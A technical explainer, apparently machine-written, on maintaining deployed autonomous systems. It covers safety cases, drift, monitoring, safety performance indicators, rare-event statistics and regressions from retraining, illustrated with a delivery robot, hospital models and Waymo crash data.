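# Maintaining deployed autonomous systems: monitoring, retraining, re-validation and their cost

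## What a safety case says about a system in service

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, which drive with nobody in the driver's seat, some military target-recognition systems, some medical software, and language-model agents that write and run code for a user. Few of these systems stay the same after release. Suppliers correct faults and retrain models, operators put them to new uses, and the streets, hospitals and computer networks around them change. Maintenance means all the engineering work on a system after release, including monitoring and testing as well as repair.

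Much of that work depends on the safety case, the argument that the system is safe enough to use. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley had already called the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft regulations. Manufacturers will have to run audited safety management over a system's full life cycle and keep monitoring its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

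### What the argument covers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses the same wording, as Wagner and Carlan (2024) note in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. The British standards body BSI, in its vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), uses "acceptably safe", which is more accurate because some risk remains after all the planned safeguards are in place. The argument has to show that this residual risk is tolerable.

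All these definitions tie the conclusion to a particular system, use and environment. For software, the system is a release, which is one fixed version of the program and its trained models that someone with authority has approved for use. The environment is usually described as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is approved to operate. According to Sidley, the UN draft requires a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the vehicle will meet.

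Real domains can have quite specific limits. When the robotaxi company Waymo started fully autonomous rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, its domain included ordinary roads but excluded limited-access highways and parking lots in densely populated urban areas. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds that highways might be included later. So the company can change these limits, and each change needs its own evidence.

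*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a study for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are assertions about a property of the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and arguments are the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. A top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute directly, so engineers break it into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute it. An assumption is a claim that someone asserts without justification.

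According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a safety case can range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence. The Ministry also distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole live body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at one moment. Managers and regulators sign the report, so a reader can learn little about the system running today from a signature on a two-year-old report.

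### A safety case for a delivery robot

An imaginary robot weighs 40 kg empty and carries parcels along pavements at up to 6 km/h. The top claim of its safety case is "Release 3.2 is acceptably safe for delivering parcels on the pavements of one named district, by day, at up to 6 km/h." Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Detection: the robot detects a person in its path from at least 6 m away in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters | Engineers replayed 10,000 encounters, recorded on the district's pavements, through release 3.2; it detected the person too late, or not at all, in 4 |
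| Stopping: from full speed the robot comes to rest within 1.5 seconds and 1.5 m | 300 braking tests on wet and dry paving with a 20 kg load |
| Crossing: the robot enters the road only at mapped crossings and only on a green signal | 50,000 simulated crossings, 400 supervised real ones and a check of the map |

The case also explicitly assumes that nobody on the pavement travels faster than 10 km/h, because a by-law bans bicycles and scooters there, and that the operator never loads more than 20 kg.

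The argument justifies the steps from the right-hand column to the left, and from the three sub-claims to the top one. Part of it is arithmetic. In the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, it covers 1.5 m, and a person running towards it at 10 km/h covers about 4.2 m. The total of 5.7 m is just under the 6 m at which the robot detects people, so it stops before the runner arrives. Other steps are weaker. Going from 10,000 recorded encounters to next month's encounters is an extrapolation, and the belief that the three sub-claims cover every hazard that matters rests partly on expert judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence ranks deduction as the most credible kind of argument, followed by induction from evidence, then judgement. Wagner and Carlan observe that safety arguments are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

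The fragment is incomplete. It allows one late or missed detection in 1,000 encounters, so a full case would also need evidence that a loaded robot at walking pace seldom hurts the person it bumps into.

The evidence comes from two kinds of checking. Verification establishes whether the system meets its written requirements, such as whether the robot stops within 1.5 m. Validation establishes whether a system that meets those requirements is fit for its job, such as whether 6 m of detection and 1.5 m of stopping are enough among pedestrians on a real pavement. At a minimum, the UK Ministry of Defence wants evidence that the system has met its safety requirements and that the set of requirements is itself valid. Whenever an engineer replaces "the robot is safe around people" with "the robot meets requirements R", Bloomfield and colleagues ask for a side claim showing that R is well defined,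 complete and valid.

After release, the braking tests remain valid as long as the robot, its software and its load stay the same. Validation evidence also depends on the street, so changes there can make it outdated even if the robot is the same.

### Kinds of maintenance, and where retraining fits

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of an international standard, defines the four usual types of software maintenance by their purpose. Corrective maintenance changes a product after delivery to fix discovered problems. Adaptive maintenance keeps it usable in a changed or changing environment. IEEE's overview *Software maintenance* gives operating-system upgrades and database migrations as examples. Perfective maintenance improves the product, for instance its performance or the information it gives users. Preventive maintenance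 corrects latent faults before they appear in live operation.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft lists a fifth kind, additive maintenance, which covers new functions. Many organisations count this as perfective maintenance. The draft classes emergency maintenance, which most engineers would call a hotfix, as corrective maintenance. It is an unscheduled change that keeps a system running, perhaps with some functions switched off, until a proper correction is ready. Sustainment is the armed forces' usual word for maintenance, but the draft defines it slightly more broadly to include operating the system.

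Retraining means changing a model's learned parameters with new data, usually without touching the program code. It is still maintenance, since the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft applies the term to data and documents as well as code. Its category depends on the reason for doing it. Suppose the robot's supplier retrains the person detector. The retraining is corrective if robots have been bumping into people with pushchairs, adaptive if the district has started to get snow, and perfective if the aim is to make the robot hesitate less at litter bins. It is preventive if an engineer has found mislabelled images that have not yet caused any robot to misbehave.

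The safety case depends less on these categories, which record why someone made a change, than on how the change affected the robot's behaviour. A modest perfective retraining can undermine the detection sub-claim as much as a corrective one. After either, the supplier has a new release, but the 10,000 encounters are evidence about the old one.

### Four ways to leave the safety case

A safety case covers a system only while the running version, its use, its operating environment, and current knowledge of its hazards all match what the case assumed.

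The software version is the easiest to check. If the supplier ships release 3.3 with the retrained detector, it may detect people as well as 3.2 did, or it may have become worse at detecting some of them (a regression). Until someone replays the encounters, or shows by change impact analysis (working out which claims and evidence a change affects) that the old results still apply, no evidence supports the detection sub-claim for 3.3. Conversely, if the supplier approves 3.3 and withdraws 3.2, a robot that missed the download is running software that no current safety case covers.

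The way a system is used tends to change without any engineer being involved. For example, the operator wins a contract to deliver bottled water and starts loading 40 kg instead of 20. The software is unchanged, but the loaded robot now weighs 80 kg rather than 60, and with the same braking force it needs about 1.9 seconds and 1.8 m to stop. A runner covers 5.3 m in that time, so together they cover 7.1 m, more than the 6 m the safety argument allows.

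Now suppose the robot and its load stay the same, but the city lifts its by-law and electric scooters appear on the pavement at 20 km/h. A scooter travels 8.3 m while the robot stops, so the sum rises to 9.8 m. This is an example of drift, a change over time in what the system encounters while its software stays the same. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) uses terms from earlier work to distinguish the "world as imagined" by designers from the "world as observed" in operation. People who study autonomous systems are often concerned about the gap between the two, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a growing awareness that static safety arguments risk becoming obsolete as conditions change.

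The knowledge condition can fail even when nothing else has changed. Release 3.2 is still running, loads are under 20 kg and the by-law is still in force when an engineer preparing a demonstration notices that the robot rolls straight towards a colleague who has crouched to tie a shoelace. She checks the 10,000 encounters and finds people walking, standing and using wheelchairs, but nobody crouching. The robot is as dangerous as it was the day before, but the detection sub-claim no longer has the support everyone thought it had. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish two types. The gap in the recordings is an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt the claim. A measured rate of missed people above one in 1,000 would be a rebutting defeater, which gives a reason to believe the claim is false.

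Discovering new problems is an ordinary part of operating a system. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft gives as one reason for maintenance that use may reveal problems that verification, validation and acceptance testing missed. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, new evidence that undermines a previously accepted argument calls the whole safety case into question, and the system's safety must be assessed again. The project may then need to gather more evidence, repair the system or withdraw it from service, depending on how seriously the discovery undermines the safety case.

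The same procedure lists nine changes that should prompt a revision, and most fall under the four headings. Modifications and repairs change the version. New activities, or use beyond the original design intent, change the use. The list also includes changes to the operating environment and information from accidents or inspections. A change in the organisation that manages safety, such as handing the work to a contractor, fits less neatly. It belongs under use wherever the argument relies on particular people doing particular jobs, as the robot's argument relies on the operator to weigh the parcels.

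### Outside the safety case, and unsafe

Being outside a safety case and being unsafe are different conditions, and either can occur without the other.

Suppose the operator sends ten robots into the neighbouring district, where the pavements are wide, flat and almost empty. The safety case covers only their usual district, so the robots are outside it as soon as they arrive. They are probably safer there than in their usual district, but there is no evidence for this, because nobody has recorded encounters in the new district or checked its crossings against the map. Extending the safety case might take a week's work and no change to the robot.

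In the crouching pedestrian example, by contrast, the fleet was within its safety case but unsafe for anyone who bent down in front of it. For months before the engineer's discovery, every robot ran the approved release, carried permitted loads, kept to its district and was consistent with everything known at the time. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are in fact true. The safety argument for the robots looked valid but was unsound from the start, because it rested on the assumption that the recorded encounters were representative of people on pavements.

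A definition that required every premise to be true would be impossible to apply, since no operator could ever establish that it held. The definition used here is looser, and may seem too generous in counting that fleet as "within" its safety case. It also means that an operator that cuts its monitoring budget will discover fewer false premises, so its robots will stay within their safety case on paper for longer. The UK Ministry of Defence partly addresses this by requiring people to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". Under that rule, the robot's supplier can't wait for someone to crouch and has to pay people to look for whoever is missing from the recordings.

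## Changes in the world and how monitoring detects them

The robot's safety case had a gap for crouching pedestrians from the first day, and another would open if the city lifted its scooter ban. To find such gaps, the supplier has to keep measuring what happens on the street. Different changes require different measurements.

### What can change in the data

A model receives an input, x, for which there is a correct answer, y. For the robot's person detector, x is a camera image and y is whether a person is in the path. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer in a particular setting. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

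P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Statisticians name each kind of drift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In winter, for example, the robot encounters people in hooded coats and under umbrellas. The images are new, but the correct answer for any given image is the same as it would have been in July. The detector may still get worse, because its training data contained few umbrellas.

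In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the local school closes for the summer, and the share of images with a person in the path falls from 10% to 2%, but the people who still appear look the same as before. If the detector finds 99.9% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty images, its precision (the share of its detections that are real people) falls from 92% in term time to 67% in the holidays, even though the detector hasn't changed.

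This effect can make a sound model appear to be failing. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, a score that combines precision and recall (the share of true cases the model finds) fell from 0.881 over the first month of testing to 0.777 over twelve months. The score depends on the share of claims that insurers denied, which also fell, from 45% to 33%. A second measure, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

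In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the city reprograms its traffic lights so that cars may turn across a crossing while the pedestrian signal is green. The robot's camera records the same green signal as before, but "safe to cross" is now often the wrong answer.

The categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) equals P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x), so label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well. For example, a blurred shape on the pavement is less likely to be a child in the holidays. It is clearer to use "concept drift" only for changes that a new P(y) does not explain. A single real change can also fit two categories. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives new laboratory instruments as an example of a change in the inputs and new treatment guidelines as an example of concept drift, but a new instrument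 that reads 5% high also changes what a given reading implies about the patient.

The practical consequence is that concept drift can leave P(x) exactly as it was. No amount of watching the inputs will then reveal it.

### How much models degrade in service

Some of the best recent evidence comes from hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds.

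Kopanitsa compared each system with its own results from before release, mainly on two measures. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks match what happens. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The table gives each measure before release, in the first six months after release, and later.

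| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Wait for the true outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

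In systems A and B, AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have seen almost no decline, even though the number of patients crossing the alert threshold could already have changed.

The patients had changed little, and changes in demographics were weakly associated with the loss of calibration (standardised coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06). Missing inputs were more strongly associated with it (−0.21 to −0.42). In A and B, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. So the models seem to have lost calibration mainly because of changes in how and when staff entered data.

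Four systems in one organisation is a small sample, and the associations do not prove causation. Kopanitsa also excluded systems whose owners frequently retrained them, so the numbers describe models that nobody maintained. Useful alerts can also make a model look less accurate, because if staff act on a warning and prevent the deterioration, the prediction appears wrong afterwards. A and B, which put patients on an escalation list or raised alerts, lost the most calibration, and some of that loss may reflect deterioration that staff prevented.

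Other studies find slower decline, or none. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes hospital mortality models, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, that stayed effective for over a year and then declined gradually. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a suicide-risk model trained on pooled past data lost an average of 5.1% of its AUROC after two years and 12.1% after eight, relative to a freshly trained model. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use over 16 series. Most showed no gradual decline, but a few had sudden jumps in error, and one of those later recovered without retraining.

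*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) made the claim that models age widely known. Vela and colleagues combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, chosen for having no abrupt changes. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided the later error by the error at training time. They observed degradation in 91% of the combinations. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate. They concluded that data drift alone can neither explain model failures nor be used to decide when to retrain.

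The 91% figure is not a forecast, though people often quote it as one. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, and the same caution applies to robots and cars. The simulated models predicted things like flight delays and next-day share prices, and none of them was in service. The evidence as a whole supports the weaker conclusion that there is no standard rate of decay. A supplier that retrains every January will do it too early for some models and too late for others, so it needs monitoring to know when each one needs retraining.

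### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

An input monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually the training or validation data. The simplest monitors count missing and late values. More complex ones calculate a distance between the recent and reference distributions. The population stability index, for example, sorts inputs into bins and adds up (p − q) · ln(p / q) over the bins, where p is a bin's share of recent inputs and q its share of the reference set. If the share of the robot's images taken after dark rises from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.08. Whether 0.08 matters depends on how well the robot detects people after dark, which the index does not measure.

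Input monitors are fast and don't need labels (correct answers supplied by a person or a later event). *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies, including one of a phishing detector whose monitor reported drift within 18 seconds while the system handled 2,300 requests a second. Somebody then has to work out what each alarm means, because a statistical test can show that a distribution has changed without showing whether the cause is a software fault or the season. Nirujan and colleagues note that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. The choice of distance measure also matters, since some measures react early to a change and others accumulate steadier evidence.

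Monitoring statistics can also miss the problem. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a mobile operator will leave. The model's precision fell sharply in the second test period, and neither the stability index nor the share of missing values explained the drop.

An output monitor tracks what the system produces: how often the robot brakes, how confident its detections are, how often two sensors disagree. This too takes seconds or days and needs no labels. It reveals label shift well, because a change in the number of people on the pavement soon changes the number of detections. But a rise in braking could come from a new school or a dirty lens, and an engineer has to look at recordings to find out which. The monitor also misses confident mistakes, as when the robot failed to detect the crouching colleague and neither braked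 nor recorded any doubt.

An outcome monitor compares the system's answers with what turned out to be true. It is the most reliable way to detect concept drift because it is the only one of these monitors that measures errors directly, but it is also the slowest. For Kopanitsa's systems, the true outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to become known, whereas missing inputs were visible immediately and tended to increase before or while calibration declined.

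Measuring outcomes also takes a lot of labelling time. The robot's detection claim allows one late or missed detection in 1,000 encounters, so checking it requires thousands of labelled encounters. If a person needs 30 seconds to label each one, 10,000 encounters take about 83 hours, and the supplier would have to repeat that work for every period it wants to check.

Even counting crashes takes a lot of work. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, removed hundreds of duplicate reports from the federal database. They then discarded about a quarter of the remaining reports, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged 22% of the 736 crashes left to be serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. Companies do not have to report their mileage,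 so the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

A supplier that can't afford to label everything can use the cheap monitors to decide where to look, and also label a small random sample to catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence, which those monitors will never flag. It is hard to say how well such combinations work over several years, because many of the studies in the Nirujan review propose designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluate them in long-term production use.

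### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to determine what a monitor's measurements mean for the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a comparison between a metric and a threshold. The metric must be measured rather than calculated from theory, and the comparison must be either true or false and relate to a particular claim in the safety case. If the comparison is false, the claim is false too, and someone has to repair the argument.

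For the robot, one indicator could be the share of encounters in which it first detects a person at less than 6 m, with a threshold of one in 1,000. Another could be the top speed of anything on the pavement, with a threshold of 10 km/h. The second would have detected the scooters on the day they appeared, before they hit anything. Ride smoothness makes a robotaxi more pleasant for passengers, but it is an ordinary performance indicator if no safety claim depends on it.

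Leading indicators, like the scooter speed, can give warning before anyone gets hurt. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, by Ratiu and colleagues. The standard also requires companies to record which configuration each measurement came from, and to consider whether an update needs new indicators.

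A single bad event does not always violate an indicator. Koopman and Kane point out that if the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident may be the one allowed. Engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether there have been too many. An indicator therefore differs from a safety monitor inside the vehicle, which has to act within milliseconds.

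Ratiu and colleagues set out what must be true for indicators to keep a safety case valid: the indicators cover the case well enough, people analyse violations in time, and the response prevents losses. They then listed eleven challenges to these claims.

An indicator can show that a claim in a safety case is false, but it cannot show that the claim is true. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for every one to have an indicator, and in an open environment perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. In many such cases, the car had stopped to avoid a risk, and nobody showed that any of them had definitely injured anyone, so an indicator that counted crashes could have stayed true throughout. Field reports sometimes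 reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, such as robotaxis passing stopped school buses, but this depends on someone outside the company noticing and complaining.

The remaining challenges are that a leading indicator may not leave enough time to act, analysts may not find the cause, and a restriction such as a lower speed may not be enough. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators with meta-SPIs. One fires when an indicator's threshold is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the last violation, so in effect it measures whether the safety team has enough people. Another fires when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, so it cannot prevent that loss. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper reports no trial on a fleet.

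Another weakness is that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint has been violated, but not the probability of failure (*CUBICS*, 2026). In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are r/(r+s+2), s/(r+s+2) and 2/(r+s+2). Their traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing, so belief in its performance started at 0.956, disbelief at 0.043 and uncertainty at 0.001, before they added some uncertainty for the quality of the data. During simulated driving, each period without violations raised confidence in the claim, and violations lowered it immediately.

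The method gives more information than a yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it reports is only as reliable as the measurements. If the robot's supplier had counted misses with the robot's own detector, it would have recorded no violations during the months when the detector was missing crouching pedestrians, and the reported confidence would have risen.

### Waiting for rare events

Lagging indicators are also limited because serious events are rare. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and normally has one event of some kind per million miles would record only about two a week. That rate is close to the one IIHS researchers found when they counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the Waymo rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

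In five weeks the fleet drives ten million miles, so its engineers expect ten events. The actual number will vary by chance. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k events when the engineers expect μ is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. Suppose the engineers raise an alarm at 16 or more events. With μ = 10, the probability of reaching 16 by chance is 4.9%, so about one test in twenty gives a false alarm. If the true rate has doubled, μ is 20 and the probability of reaching 16 is 84%. So the test usually detects a doubling, after five weeks and about twenty events, and misses it about one time in six.

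Some events are a hundred times rarer, at one per 100 million miles. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly this often, according to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017). At that rate, the fleet would average ten fatal crashes per billion miles, a distance that takes it 500 weeks, or more than nine years, to drive. If the rate doubled, there would be about ten extra fatal crashes in that time. Waymo now drives over four million miles a week and would still need nearly five years, during which it will have replaced its software many times. Proving a low accident rate in the first place is slow for the same reason.

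Large changes can be detected sooner. For the same rare event, the two-million-mile fleet averages one event in 50 weeks. An alarm triggered by four or more events in that period has a 1.9% chance of being false when the rate hasn't changed, and it detects a tenfold increase 99% of the time. A lagging indicator can therefore detect a very large increase within a year, but not a moderate one.

#### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

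The 4.9% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test, and repeated testing raises the overall chance. If a safety team repeats the five-week test ten times in a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.951^10, or about 39%. If it checks the latest five weeks every Monday, the probability is higher still, because those checks include the original ten and many more. Watching many indicators has the same effect. With twenty independent indicators, each with a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in any five-week period is 63%.

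Raising the alarm threshold from 16 events to 20 cuts the chance of a false alarm across a year's ten tests to about 3%. But each test then has only a 53% chance of detecting a doubled rate, so the team will often have to wait another five weeks for the next test.

Vaccine regulators have faced this problem for longer than robotaxi companies. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compare events after vaccination with their normal rate, using a method called MaxSPRT. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains the method. At each look, analysts calculate how much better the data fit a raised rate than the normal one. For Poisson counts above the expected number, the result is c · ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), where c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected.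 Sixteen events against an expected ten give 1.52, so the count is about 4.6 times as probable under the best-fitting raised rate as under the normal rate. Before surveillance begins, the analysts use the number of planned looks and the data they expect at each to set a critical value that keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme at a chosen level. They declare a signal as soon as the result exceeds that value.

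The correction assumes that the events are real. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* deals with events that are counted and later removed, which also happens with crash reports. If 16 reports trigger an alarm and a quarter of them turn out not to be crashes, 12 remain, a number that a healthy fleet reaches or exceeds in 30% of five-week periods. The cost of false alarms will offset some of the money a company saves by spending less on checking reports.

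#### Near-misses as a substitute

The other way to shorten the wait is to count more frequent events, such as near-misses. A near-miss can be defined by the same measurement as a crash, with a looser threshold. In the car-following simulations of *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), a crash means the gap between two cars reaches zero, and a conflict means it falls below 30 feet. If conflicts are a hundred times as frequent as the crashes that matter, counting them shortens the 500-week test to five weeks.

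This works only while the ratio of near-misses to crashes stays about the same. A new release might follow other cars more closely but brake more reliably, which would mean more near-misses and fewer crashes. A new blind spot would be worse, because a vehicle does not record a near-miss with something it fails to detect, so the near-miss count could fall while the danger rises. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with later results from lagging ones, and recalibrating. For fatal crashes, that comparison would again require the nine-year wait, so companies have to use less serious crashes and assume that the serious ones follow a similar pattern.

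### Alarms caused by growth

Suppose the fleet's alarm is set at 16 events in five weeks, and the company then doubles the fleet. The cars now drive four million miles a week, and the expected number of events in five weeks is 20, even if each car drives as well as before. The alarm fires with a probability of 84%, the same as if the accident rate had doubled instead, because the expected number of events is the rate multiplied by the miles.

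Waymo's record in Los Angeles is a real example. The company reported 69 collisions in the county in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). From 2023 to 2026, however, the company's rate fell from 57 collisions per million miles to fewer than six. That is still far above 1.28 because it includes minor contacts. In 82 of the 186 collisions in the county by early October 2026, the robotaxi was standing still. A safety claim tied to an indicator with a threshold of 100 collisions a year would have been judged false while the driving was improving.

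Dividing the count by miles is the right fix for a claim about how well the cars drive, which an indicator based on the raw count never tested. Fleet growth also helps, because the larger fleet collects its ten million miles in two and a half weeks.

But some claims are about totals. A fire department loses time with every blocked fire engine, however many miles the robotaxis drove that week. If the company claims in its safety case that the fleet will obstruct emergency crews no more than once a month, doubling the fleet can make the claim false even if the software stays the same. In that case the alarm is correct, and the company has to improve the cars or limit their number.

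Growth can also change where the cars drive. Suppose the rate is 0.8 events per million miles in an easy city and 1.6 in a difficult one. With three quarters of the miles in the easy city, the overall rate is 1.0. If expansion reverses the proportions, the overall rate rises to 1.4, even though the rate in each city is unchanged. Real differences between cities can be large. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Tracking each city separately prevents a change in the mix of cities from looking like a change in safety, but each rate is then based on fewer miles, so alarms take longer.

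Sometimes a measured risk rises only because data collection has improved. When American researchers tested their weekly vaccine surveillance on older vaccines, the newer whooping-cough vaccine appeared to carry a higher risk of seizures than the old one, the reverse of what earlier trials had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes the result mostly to better data collection over time. Similarly, a robotaxi company that installs better impact sensors would probably record more impacts even if its cars were hitting things no more often.

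An alarm of this kind is a reason to check the mileage, the mix of places and the reporting before anyone retrains a model. These checks take staff time, and the number of alarms tends to rise with the size of the fleet. If the mileage doubles and the analysis team doesn't grow, violations will start to repeat before anyone has explained the previous ones.

A falling overall rate can also be misleading. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. The company's crash record was far better than human drivers', but construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so even a serious problem there barely changes the overall rate. Detecting such a problem requires a separate indicator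 for construction zones, with its own threshold and a count of how often the cars enter them.

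## How updates and retraining introduce new faults

When monitoring reveals a fault, the supplier usually issues an update, which can introduce new faults. Software engineers have long limited this risk by dividing a program into parts with strict boundaries, so that someone can rewrite a robot's battery code without affecting how it crosses a road. Such boundaries are much harder to maintain in trained models.

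### Entanglement

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems often incur massive maintenance costs after release. One cause is what they called entanglement. A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so changing one input can alter how it uses the rest.

Suppose the robot's person detector combines camera images with distance readings from a laser scanner, and the supplier fits a more precise scanner and retrains the detector. The new detector relies more on the distance readings and less on outlines in the image, and it works better on most pavements. But next to a glass bus shelter, reflections spoil the distance readings. The new detector may miss people there whom the old one found by their outlines, even though the camera has not changed.

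Sculley and colleagues summarised the idea as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to learning settings and the choice of training data as well as to inputs. It also applies to retraining meant to correct a known fault. If the supplier adds 2,000 pictures of crouching people to the training data, retraining alters the same parameters that the detector uses to recognise everyone else.

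Other software can also come to depend on a model's errors. Imagine that the detector in release 3.2 reports everyone as half a metre closer than they are. Engineers noticed that the robot was stopping too early, so they set the braking code to brake at a reported distance of 5.5 m, which is actually 6 m. Release 3.3 has a new detector without the error, so the robot now brakes when a person is actually 5.5 m away. But the robot and a person running towards it cover 5.7 m between them while it stops, so it is still moving when they meet. The new detector is more accurate and the braking code is unchanged, so only a test of the two together would reveal the fault.

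Sculley and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model fits itself to a badly calibrated signal and somebody then corrects the signal without telling anyone. Their usual remedy is to freeze a copy of the signal for other software to use until engineers have checked the new version. However, the frozen copy goes out of date, and maintaining several versions at once costs money.

The dependent software may itself be a model. A team that needs slightly different predictions can train a second model to correct the output of the first, and later a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model in the chain can make the whole system worse. The people making a change may also not know about some dependencies. If a city used the robots' logged detections to time its pedestrian crossings, a new detector with fewer false alarms could shorten the green signal, and the robots'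 supplier might never find out.

The paper argues from engineers' experience and does not estimate how often an update causes harm. Later researchers have measured part of the effect in trained models by running old and new versions on the same cases.

### Counting what got worse

A case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

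NFR = (number of cases where the old model is right and the new model is wrong) / N

Here N is the total number of test cases. A positive flip is an old error that the new model corrects.

Suppose a supplier runs two versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, so the number of errors falls from 500 to 400. If the new version corrected 300 of the old errors, it also made 200 new ones.

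| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

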